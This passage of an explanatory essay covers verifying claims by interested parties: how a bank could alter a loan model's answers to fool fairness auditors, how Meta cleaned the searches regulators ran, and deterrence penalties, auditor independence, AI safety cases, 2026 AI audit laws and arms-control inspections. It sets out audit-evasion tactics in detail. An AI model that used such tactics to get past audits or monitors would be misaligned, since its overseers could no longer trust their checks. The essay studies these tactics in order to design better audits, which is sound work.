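| Audit | Altered answers | Share altered | Chance of a small enough gap | Chance that 20 control questions expose the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 20,000 files | 100 | 0.5% | 100% | 9.5% |
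| Hidden reading, pool of 50,000 | 250 | 0.5% | about 50% | 9.5% |
| Hidden reading, pool of 50,000 | 470 | 0.9% | about 95% | 17% |
| Hidden reading, pool of 50,000 | 991 | 2.0% | over 95% | 33% |

The gambler is no more likely to be caught by a control question than the cheat is by an ordinary audit. The regulator benefits because the gambler now fails half the time.

She needs a large sample to learn much from a gap in approval rates. In an audit of 400 files, a model that approved both groups at a rate of 60% would show a gap of more than 5 points by chance about 28% of the time.

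Godinot and colleagues trained models on three datasets, calculated how many answers a cheat would alter to hide half of each gap, and put the results into their detection formula. The regulator reads half the pool and has 50 control questions, of which the figures imply that the provider recognises one in five. These are three of their seven settings:

| Data and groups | Real gap | Altered, ordinary audit | Altered, hidden reading | Caught, ordinary audit | Caught, hidden reading |
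|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card customers, by sex | 2.8 points | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Criminal defendants, by race | 16.4 points | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Social media posts, by language | 0.8 points | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection often roughly doubles, but this depends on how cautious the cheat is. In all seven settings, the theorem's margin was larger than the allowed gap, so the cheat could not reach the recommended target and removed the entire gap instead. The cheat in the ordinary audit removed only half the gap, which meant altering half the share of answers. A bolder cheat would alter fewer answers and be less likely to be exposed.

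Only 8% of the posts in the pool belonged to the smaller language group, so the provider needed just a handful of alterations, and even 50 control questions rarely caught them. Godinot and colleagues recommend reading equal numbers from each group where possible. They also suggest making the provider answer for the smallest group first, so that any later cheating must happen in the larger group, where each alteration changes the gap less.

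The method assumes that a regulator can force the bank to take part and that the pool resembles the people who actually apply. It also relies on the control questions to connect the pool to real lending. The digest proves that the bank did not change its answers after giving them, but the bank could have produced all of them with a model it never uses on customers.

### Using what the auditor already knows

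A regulator who has none of the bank's real decisions may still have data on what the right decisions would be, such as records of which borrowers repaid their loans. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study how she could use such data to catch a cheat. Their idea is that a bank that alters its answers to look fair will usually also look less accurate, because it is departing from its best predictions.

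She sets a threshold for how far the bank's answers may differ from her data before she considers them implausible. A bank that discriminates but answers honestly fails the fairness test. If it alters too many answers, it passes that test but fails the plausibility test.

The auditor must keep her data secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if a bank knows which answers she would consider plausible, it can always find some that are also fair, provided any exist. A public dataset therefore doesn't protect her from a bank that has also read it.

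If the data are secret, the bank's best plan in their model is to move from its real answers to the nearest fair ones and hope that these are plausible. Let τ be the regulator's threshold and δ the distance from her data to the nearest fair answers. If δ is zero, her own data show no gap and she has no chance of detecting the cheat. If δ equals τ, she is certain to detect it. In between, with n files and every plausible model equally likely, her chance is

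1 − (1/W) × [∫ sinⁿθ dθ + (δ/τ)(1 − δ²/τ²)^((n−1)/2)],

where the integral runs from 0 to arccos(δ/τ) and W is the same integral from 0 to π/2.

The published formula has a minus sign inside the brackets where the proof gives a plus sign. With two files and δ half as large as τ, it gives an impossible 116%, while the corrected formula gives 5.8%. A lower bound that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues derive from the published formula fails for the same reason. With 400 files and δ a tenth of τ, the corrected formula gives an encouraging 74%, but it assumes that the bank's model is drawn at random from all the plausible ones, and a real bank's model is not.

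The experiments were less encouraging. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained models to predict whether people in Minnesota had jobs, and to recognise features such as smiles in photographs of celebrities. They then cheated by applying four standard methods for making models fairer only to the answers the auditor would see. This could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. Next, they set the threshold at the error rate of their most accurate model for each task, and increased the audit from 100 files to 5,000. The gap that a cheat could hide fell to zero only for smiles, which are easy to recognise, so honest models make few errors and altered answers stand out. In the other cases, some unfairness remained undetectable however many files the auditor used.

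Loans are more like the jobs example than the smiles example. The models that Godinot and colleagues trained to predict credit card defaults were about 82% accurate. Altering two answers out of 400 changes a model's accuracy by at most half a percentage point, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary error. The regulator's data will also be incomplete, because nobody knows whether applicants whom lenders refused would have repaid.

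### How Meta cleaned up what regulators searched for

A company can also pass a test by fixing only what the test examines. Jeff Horwitz described such a case from internal company documents in the Reuters article *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, first published on 31 December 2025.

In 2024, Japanese regulators were worried about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used AI to fake celebrity endorsements. Meta, which owns both platforms, feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

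Meta's Ad Library is a public database that can be searched by keyword. The company realised that the regulators were using it as a simple test of how well Meta dealt with scams. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find fraudulent advertisements. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent, both from the library and from the platforms. According to the documents, the aim was to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

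Within a few months, the staff were finding fewer than 100 such advertisements a week, and for four days they found none. A ruling-party legislator told a local news outlet that fraudulent advertisements were already decreasing. Japan did not introduce the verification rules, although the article does not show that the clean searches were the reason.

Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" that it has used in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand, and compiled keyword lists to imitate searches that regulators in each country might make. It also changed the library to show only active advertisements by default, which hid those it had already blocked. Meta also had its systems recheck advertisements for violations when a new search brought them up.

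Andy Stone, a spokesman for Meta, told Reuters that this was not misleading. He said the company removes the same advertisements from its platforms, so fewer scams in the library means fewer scams overall. He added that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater".

The deletions were real, as Stone says, but this makes the tactic harder to detect than the bank's. The bank gives the regulator one answer and its customers another, and a control question can expose the difference. The Japanese searches showed advertisements that were really on the platforms, so there was no false answer to catch, but the results no longer represented the advertisements that nobody searched for. If the popular keywords covered 5% of all scam advertisements, deleting those advertisements would cut the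 regulators' count to zero but the true total by only 5%.

A random sample of all advertisements would have been a better test, because Meta could have improved the result only by removing scams in general. Keeping the keywords secret would also have helped. A bank could copy the tactic by approving more of the real applicants who resemble the usual test files, so the regulator should choose new files for each audit.

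### What each kind of access can show

Some of these problems arise because the regulator sees only answers. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that the ability to query a system is the minimum an auditor needs. They also write that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee holds only if the provider runs the same system for the auditor as for everyone else and leaves its answers alone. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that rigorous audits need more than queries. An auditor might also get the system's internals, meaning its code and weights, or the records of how the provider trained it:

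| Access | Claims it can support | Claims it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The system gave different answers to these two files; the gap in a large random sample is about 6 points | The system never uses ethnicity; the bank did not intend the gap |
| Internals | This scorecard gives the neighbourhood rating no weight; this copy of the model has a gap of about 6 points on files that the bank has never seen | The bank had good reasons for choosing this model; its staff enter accurate data and follow the model's decisions |
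| Training records | The bank tested a model with a smaller gap and rejected it; the training data included past decisions by loan officers | The finished model treats this applicant fairly; the records are complete |

As with incoherent pairs, the regulator can use queries to prove that ethnicity affects some decisions, but finding no example does not prove that it never does.

With access to the internals, she can run the model on her own computer, where the bank cannot see her questions or alter the answers. She then needs neither the pool nor the encryption. If the model is a linear scorecard, she can also tell from its weights how it scores every possible applicant. The scorecard in the earlier example gives 3 points for each step on the neighbourhood rating, so she can see that the neighbourhood matters before testing any files. She cannot read the weights of a large neural network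 this way, so she still has to test it, but she can use how the score responds to small changes in a file to choose what to test next.

Querying the model or inspecting its internals does not reveal what the bank knew. This gap matters more in the United States now that the federal rule no longer includes the effects test. Training records might show that the bank compared 20 models of similar accuracy and chose one that relied heavily on neighbourhood, despite an analyst's warning. They can also show how extensively the bank searched for a model with harmless-looking explanations. But the bank wrote and stores these records, and it is hard to tell whether a missing file was removed or never existed.

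### Is the tested system the one that customers face?

A bank that gives a regulator a model's weights may have handed over a different model from the one it uses. To find out, the regulator has to compare the copy's decisions with those that customers actually received, because inspecting the copy alone cannot show whether the bank uses it.

If she has a copy of the model, she can take customers at random, run their files through it and see whether the results match their letters. If the copy and the live system disagree on 5% of applicants, checking 20 customers gives her a 64% chance of finding a mismatch, and checking 90 gives her a 99% chance. If they disagree on only 0.5%, she needs to check 919 customers for a 99% chance.

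The comparison works only if she has the file exactly as the bank's system received it, including entries that the customer never sees, such as the neighbourhood rating. Even an honest bank may have updated its model since the decision, so it needs to keep old versions and record which one it used for each application. Commitments can reveal any later change to those versions, and the proofs and secure hardware described earlier can link a decision to one of them.

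She should not let the bank choose the customers, because it can leave out the people it treated differently. She could look for missing names in the records that credit bureaus separately hold of many loans and applications. She would still miss people whom a loan officer discouraged from applying.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues warn that a platform can also change its model after a one-time audit ends, and they call for continuous or adaptive auditing. The regulator could do this by drawing a new sample of customers every month. The bank could not tailor its answers to this check, because it would have made its decisions about those customers before she chose the sample.

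## Penalties, independent auditors and courts

A regulator who checks a new sample of customers every month may well catch the bank if it lies. The risk of being caught will keep the bank honest only if it loses something when it is caught. Laws can impose that loss through fines, prison sentences and lawsuits.

### When a lie costs more than it earns

Suppose the regulator asks the bank whether its model treats ethnic groups differently. A bank that lies keeps whatever the lie earns, but it may face an audit, the audit may expose the lie, and a penalty may follow. A bank that tells the truth has no such gain and no such risk. Lying therefore does not pay if

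audit probability × detection probability × penalty > gain from lying.

Gary Becker set out the general theory in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). The condition assumes that the bank weighs average gains against average losses. The penalty includes everything the bank would lose if exposed, such as customers and reputation.

In the earlier example, hiding discrimination saved the bank £3 million in settlements. To deter that lie, the penalty has to exceed the following amounts:

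| Chance of an audit | Chance that an audit exposes the lie | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | £3 million |
| 100% | 50% | £6 million |
| 10% | 50% | £60 million |
| 10% | 10% | £300 million |
| 1% | 10% | £3 billion |

A bank that owns only £200 million cannot lose £300 million, so in the last two cases no fine would deter it. The regulator would have to audit more often or more thoroughly. Ordering the bank to pay the £3 million it had avoided would not deter it either, unless it was certain to be caught.

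As with reputation, mistaken accusations weaken the incentive to be honest, so the chance of condemning an honest bank must be subtracted from the detection probability. If an audit exposes half of all lies but also condemns one honest bank in ten, the penalty in the third row rises from £60 million to 3 / (0.1 × 0.4) = £75 million. Answering truthfully would then cost an honest bank £750,000 on average, so it might prefer not to answer. A law that punishes false answers must therefore also punish refusing to answer.

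Penalties make the bank's denial informative by discouraging banks that discriminate from denying it. Suppose these banks would each gain between nothing and £10 million by lying, with every amount equally likely. If there is no penalty for lying, they all deny discriminating, and the applicant learns nothing from a denial. If a liar can expect to lose £9 million, only one discriminating bank in ten will still lie. An applicant who thought the bank had a 25% chance of being fair should then raise that to 77% after a denial.

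But the denial has to be specific. "We are committed to fair lending" can hardly be false, so no one can be penalised for saying it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) urges AI developers to make verifiable claims, defined as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can support or undermine. "A neighbourhood rating of 15 would not have changed this decision" is such a claim. The paper adds that verification is not enough, because some important claims cannot be verified and developers' incentives also have to be aligned with the public interest.

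### Auditors whom the inspected firm chooses

So far the examiner has wanted the truth, but an auditor who depends on the bank for her next contract may prefer not to find anything. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how much this matters in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 for a typical textile plant. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

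The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants over two years:

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Whatever the two agreed | 45,000 rupees; in the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced |

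The engineers also repeated some readings at plants that had kept the usual system, to find out how honest the auditors there were. Those auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and other airborne particles, they reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, but the engineers found that only 41% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

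Under the reformed system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest auditors. The plants' emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The regulator's threat of penalties had some credibility because it had cut off the water or electricity of roughly one plant in ten during the year before the experiment.

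Across all pollutants, the engineers found 44% of readings above the limit at plants under the usual system, but auditors reported only 16%, so they disclosed at most 35% of the violations. The same calculation gives at most 86% under the reformed system. If a bank's auditors found every lie and disclosed them at these rates, the deterrence condition implies that the penalty needed to deter the £3 million lie would fall from at least £8.6 million to about £3.5 million.

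Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A higher fee does little if the plant can still pay for a favourable report, and random checks do little if auditors win business by being lenient. Gujarat's old rules already let the regulator disqualify dishonest auditors and stopped an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but false reporting was still widespread.

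A banking regulator could copy the scheme by charging lenders a levy, assigning auditors at random and having a second team repeat one audit in five. The deterrence condition would apply to the auditors too. If a bank offered an auditor £100,000 for a clean report, and a repeat audit would expose the fraud nine times out of ten, she would refuse only if exposure would cost her more than 100,000 / (0.2 × 0.9), or about £556,000. An established firm is easier to deter than a consultant about to retire because it could lose years of future fees.

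Fairness is harder to recheck than smoke emissions, though. Two engineers using the same instrument a week apart should get similar readings, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a postcode is a stand-in for ethnicity. The regulator would have to specify the test beforehand. Otherwise, it could not tell from a repeat audit whether the first report was dishonest or reflected a different professional judgement.

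### How courts question an interested witness

Courts have always had to hear from people who gain by being believed, and they let these people testify without asking the jury to trust them. If the applicant sued in an American federal court, the bank's analyst could testify about the reasons for the refusal, but under conditions that the bank does not face when it writes a letter.

The analyst testifies under oath, so lying about an important fact is perjury, which carries up to five years in prison under federal law. A bank might accept the risk of a fine as a business expense, but the analyst, who could personally go to prison, has less reason to take that risk for an employer.

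Before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The applicant's lawyer could ask for every explanation the bank generated, including those it left out of the letter. Under Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party destroys electronic records to keep them from its opponent, the judge may presume that they were unfavourable or tell the jury to do so. Silence is informative in Milgrom's model for a similar reason, but the court does not have to guess whether the records existed if other documents mention them.

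Cross-examination then keeps the bank from misleading by leaving things out. In a letter, the bank can truthfully cite the applicant's income and stop there. In court, the applicant's lawyer can ask the bank's analyst how many explanations she ran, whether any of them mentioned the applicant's neighbourhood, and whether the model would have accepted the applicant with a different rating. The analyst has to admit what was left out, lie about it under threat of prosecution, or claim not to know, and the lawyer can compare her answers with the documents.

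Perjury covers only statements that the witness knows are false. An analyst who sincerely believes a misleading LIME explanation can repeat it under oath without committing perjury, so the applicant needs an expert who can show what is wrong with it. Each side normally pays its own expert, which recreates the problem in Gujarat. The federal rules reduce this problem by making a hired expert disclose her fee, the data she considered and the cases in which she testified over the previous four years. A judge can also appoint an expert.

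All of this is slow and expensive. Few people would pay lawyers and a statistician to contest one refused loan, and a bank that knows this will take the risk of a lawsuit less seriously. A court may be good at detecting lies, but the deterrence condition also depends on the probability that a given letter reaches court, which is tiny. Lawsuits on behalf of thousands of applicants raise that probability.

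### A court decides what a credit company must explain

The most important European ruling on such explanations came from a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An operator in Austria refused the contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. When she asked how the credit company had reached that result, it sent her information that suggested she had very good credit. It said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

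An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company owed her a better explanation or a better reason for withholding one. The city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so she went to a second court, which appointed an expert. He thought she should receive the formula, the data about her, the value the company assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. He also thought the company should list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The judges saw clear signs that the information she had received was false. They worried that a right to information would be useless if a company could satisfy it with incorrect information.

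In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU data protection law gave CK a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company could not just send her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. Nor could it refuse on the grounds that the system was too complicated to explain. The Austrian court might accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the real assessment differed from what CK had been told, the company also had to explain how it had reached the real one.

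The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal duty. An explanation of a second model, like the one in the bouncer problem, would break the law even if CK found it clear and convincing. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list, so CK has a right to an explanation she can understand, but not necessarily one she can verify. A bank could still choose a counterfactual about income over one about neighbourhood, and it is unclear how far a national court would allow this.

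The company's main defence was trade secrecy, and Austrian law normally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that EU law rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. The judges may order full or partial disclosure if it goes no further than she needs to exercise her rights. They should prefer a form of disclosure that protects the secret, but they should not refuse her all information.

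In the loan example, the bank would give the judge its scorecard. The judge could keep the weights and the cut-off confidential and tell the applicant only that the bank had used her neighbourhood and that she would have got the loan with a rating of 15 instead of 5. This would give the applicant something to contest while revealing very little to a rival.

A judge who has the scorecard can also check whether the bank's letter is true. The Austrian court had asked whether it could use protected information for this check, but the Court of Justice of the European Union described handing over the information only as a way to decide what the customer may see. Data protection authorities have separate powers to investigate, and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating people's rights of access. The bank could still give the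 judge a scorecard that it does not use, so somebody has to compare the scorecard with decisions that customers received.

### Safety cases and the search for confirmation

Regulators of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants often want an explanation of a whole system instead of one decision. This explanation can take the form of a safety case, which is a developer's argument, supported by evidence, that its system is safe for a particular use. A safety case breaks a main claim into smaller ones until each rests on a test, a calculation or a document. For example, an AI developer might claim that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. It would then have to argue that the model failed realistic tests, that the tests brought out its full abilities, and that nobody could easily add the abilities it lacked later.

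*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four categories. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. The developer can also rely on the judgement of other AI systems that people have reason to trust.

A sceptical regulator may distrust a safety case because the developer writes it and wants it to succeed. Nancy Leveson, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), warns that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She recommends that engineers instead try to show how the system could be unsafe. Confirmation bias is harder to deter than lying because a sincere developer can still write a misleading safety case.

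The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. They treated the work as paperwork and missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

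Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one, and that the inquiry recommended improving the method, not abandoning it. An explicit argument at least gives critics something to challenge, whereas a developer who completes a regulator's checklist may never have to explain why it thinks the system is safe. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby propose that people writing a safety case search for defeaters, meaning reasons why a claim might be false or might not follow from its evidence. The writers would record in the document how they dealt with each one, so that a regulator could see which doubts they considered.

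Recording defeaters (reasons the safety case might be wrong) helps correct honest overconfidence, but a developer with something to hide could list ten weak objections and leave out the strong one. An outside critic with access to the system is harder to fool, especially if her pay doesn't depend on the developer. The regulator should also look closely at long arguments. If a safety case depends on ten independent claims, and each has a 95% chance of being true, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten are true, even though each looks convincing by itself.

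### What a false statement costs under the rules of 2026

Several governments and companies have recently arranged for outsiders to check AI developers. These arrangements deal mostly with catastrophic risks from the largest models and would not help a borrower who was refused a loan. But the condition that decides whether the bank lies also applies to a developer describing its own safety measures.

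Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a certain size. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, from 2028, hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does so. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but may not tie the payment to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

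These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but they leave the arrangement much closer to Gujarat's usual system than to its reformed one. The audit provisions don't stop a developer from replacing an auditor whose report it disliked, and nobody repeats a sample of the audits. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require her to work on its premises and restrict her notes. The state receives a version from which the developer has removed trade secrets and sensitive security information. The developer also writes the framework, so an accurate audit could confirm that it had followed weak rules.

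Illinois's AI safety law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The law expressly rules out private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

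Those amounts are small, since even a developer that only just falls under the law takes in about $1.4 million a day. Suppose an auditor discovers 80% of false statements, reports 35% of those, as auditors in Gujarat did at best, and the attorney general acts on half of the reports. The expected penalty for a first lie is then 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.5 × $1 million = $140,000. Even certain detection would deter only a first lie worth less than $1 million. Several false statements might count as several violations, and public exposure could cost a developer far more than the fine. The law also protects employees who report violations, and they may know things an auditor would miss.

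California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to use these organisations. Those that do may pay them at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Auditors risk suspension if they misrepresent their findings or have a conflict of interest, under procedures the agency must set up. The law gives auditors no right of access, so what they see depends on their agreement with the developer.

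If someone later sues over harm from the system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That gives developers a reason to commission audits, but also to hire several auditors and present only the most favourable report. If each auditing organisation passes an unsafe system 30% of the time, a developer that hires three has about a 66% chance of at least one pass, provided their judgements are independent. The opposing lawyer should therefore demand the other two reports. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

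The European Union relies less on the developer. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that intentionally or negligently gives the Commission false or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Even if the chance of being caught and fined that amount were one in ten, the fine would deter lies worth up to €60 million to the company. But the Commission does not have to evaluate every model, and a developer that considers an evaluation unlikely has less reason to fear a fine.

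The newest American arrangements rely on promises. Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that provides for internal controls and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. That month, Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who works alongside the developers could notice things that an annual visitor would miss. But the company can decide whom to admit and when to end the arrangement, and it faces no fine for breaking its promise.

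| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor may see | What a false statement costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | Whatever is reasonably necessary, under security rules | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million each time |
| California, SB 813 | The developer, from organisations the state approves | Whatever the developer agrees to | No new fine for the developer; an auditor can lose its approval |
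| EU AI Act | The Commission | The model, including its source code | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| White House accord | In practice, the company | In practice, what the company allows | No legal penalty under the accord |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | In practice, what the company allows | No legal penalty under the promise |

Other laws may still punish some of these lies, such as those that deceive investors or consumers. A company that expelled its evaluators would also attract attention and risk its reputation. But the European rules are the strongest of the five on the deterrence condition, if the Commission uses them. Illinois could cheaply improve its own rules by letting the state assign the auditors and having a second team repeat some of their work.

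### Should the law ask for validation instead?

If auditors can test what a system does, the law might not need to require explanations. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that regulators should give more weight to validation, which means ensuring that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. Validation is based on results, so a regulator can apply it to a model that nobody can explain. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel want tests before and after release, independent auditors, and developers who are liable for the harm their systems cause.

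The argument for validation is particularly strong between adversaries, because a bank that can choose the most flattering of a hundred explanations still cannot choose which borrowers repay. Validation also gives the regulator claims she can check, so she can punish the bank for false ones. If the bank reports that its model is 90% accurate and treats both groups' files alike, she can test both statements without asking why the model refused anyone.

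Validation has some of the same weaknesses as explanation, however. The bank can choose a favourable dataset or measure of accuracy, and if it also picks the auditor, the validation report can be false, just as a letter of explanation can. A regulator who requires validation still has to decide what counts as valid. If past loan officers refused good borrowers from minority neighbourhoods, a model can repeat their mistakes and still look accurate when tested on the records of people who got loans. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel accept that validation must not become an excuse for secrecy, and they leave open how far anyone can validate a system that keeps changing.

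A model that decides 20,000 applications with 95% accuracy makes 1,000 mistakes, and the validation report does not show the applicant whether her refusal is one of them. To contest it, she needs to know which facts the bank used and how they affected the decision. She might then show that the bank recorded her income incorrectly or persuade a judge that it should not have used her neighbourhood. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people challenge a decision effectively, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons for it.

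An explanation can serve that purpose even if the applicant does not believe it. It commits the bank to a particular account of her case. Her lawyer can check that account against the bank's records, and a court can punish the bank if it is false. CK could not test Dun & Bradstreet's model, but after the company told her that her credit was very good, the Austrian judges could see that this was inconsistent with her being refused a contract for €10 a month.

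## Verification between rival states

A judge can order a bank to open its files and a regulator can fine it for lying, but no court has such power over a nuclear state. If a state breaks an arms agreement, its rival has to detect the violation itself. The only penalty is the rival's response, such as sanctions, an attack or a build-up of the same weapons.

A state must therefore detect a rival's secret weapons programme early enough to respond before the weapon is built. Suppose it has a 10% chance of discovering the programme in any month and needs 12 months to respond. If the weapon takes 24 months to build, the state must discover the programme within the first 12, and has a 72% chance of doing so (1 − 0.9¹²). If the weapon takes 13 months, the state must discover the programme in the first month, and the chance falls to 10%.

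### What inspectors learn besides compliance

States spent $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016. Two rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspectors would learn too much. Someone who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also find out how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. They find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

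In their model, state A monitors state B, which is tempted to arm in secret. Monitoring is good enough to keep B honest if

δ[p + d(1 − p)]S ≥ δpG − k.

Here p is the chance that a year of secret work produces the weapon, and d is the chance that A detects the work if no weapon is produced that year. S is what A and B together save by avoiding an arms race, which is the most A can offer B for complying. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught and punished it, k is the yearly cost of the work, and δ is the discount factor. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain.

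Suppose the two states are disputing territory that yields $1 billion a year. With δ = 0.9, it is worth $10 billion today. An arms race would leave A with $5.5 billion and B with $3 billion, and waste the other $1.5 billion. Secret work costs B $0.1 billion a year and has a 20% chance of success. With the weapon, B could secure $8 billion, so G is 8 − 3 = 5. The condition becomes

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8d) × 1.5 ≥ 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 − 0.1,

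which requires d to be at least 0.49. If A's satellites and spies are that good, the two states can make an agreement without inspections.

If A could detect the work only 30% of the time, B would have to admit inspectors, and the agreement would also have to be safe for B. Let W be what A would get from a conflict after its inspectors had seen B's territory. A could attack, and B could expel the inspectors and start arming openly. Both states will keep the agreement only if the $10 billion is enough to give each of them at least what it could get by breaking it:

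1 + 0.9W − 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3) ≤ 10.

This holds if W, the value of a conflict to A after inspections, is at most about $6.1 billion. A conflict was worth $5.5 billion to A without inspections, so what the inspectors learn can add up to about $0.6 billion before the condition fails. If the inspectors would see enough of B's defences to make a conflict worth $7 billion to A, no agreement is possible, although both states would be better off with one. Even at the $6.1 billion limit, A would need to detect about 59% of secret work instead of 49%, because a stronger A can claim more of the territory, which leaves B with less to lose by cheating. These percentages assume that conflict is as wasteful as before.

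Coe and Vaynman prove that an agreement would always be possible if inspectors learned only whether B was complying, even if A responded slowly. With perfect detection, a violation would leave A no worse off than if it had never signed, because B would have armed anyway.

### Three attempts at arms control

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three historical periods. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers could report it in plenty of time. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because airliner factories could quickly switch to making bombers. The British feared that inspectors would discover how little ammunition and equipment they had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

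Iraq obstructed United Nations inspectors during the 1990s even though it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. The office that had hidden those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Inspections of the office and his palaces could have shown his enemies how to reach him, and the CIA had already placed agents in inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons. A refusal to be inspected, like a bank's refusal to prove something about its model, is informative only if an innocent party had little reason to refuse.

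A government that wanted Saddam Hussein gone might not have settled for proof that he had disarmed, so Coe and Vaynman go too far when they claim that the Iraq War would have been avoided if inspections had posed no danger to his regime.

The third period, the Cold War, includes a success. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but later realised that it could not accept such inspections at its own factories. It then proposed access to a single production site, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted ones. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed on this narrower method and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. Like a good property proof for a bank, the sensor provided the disputed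 information and little else.

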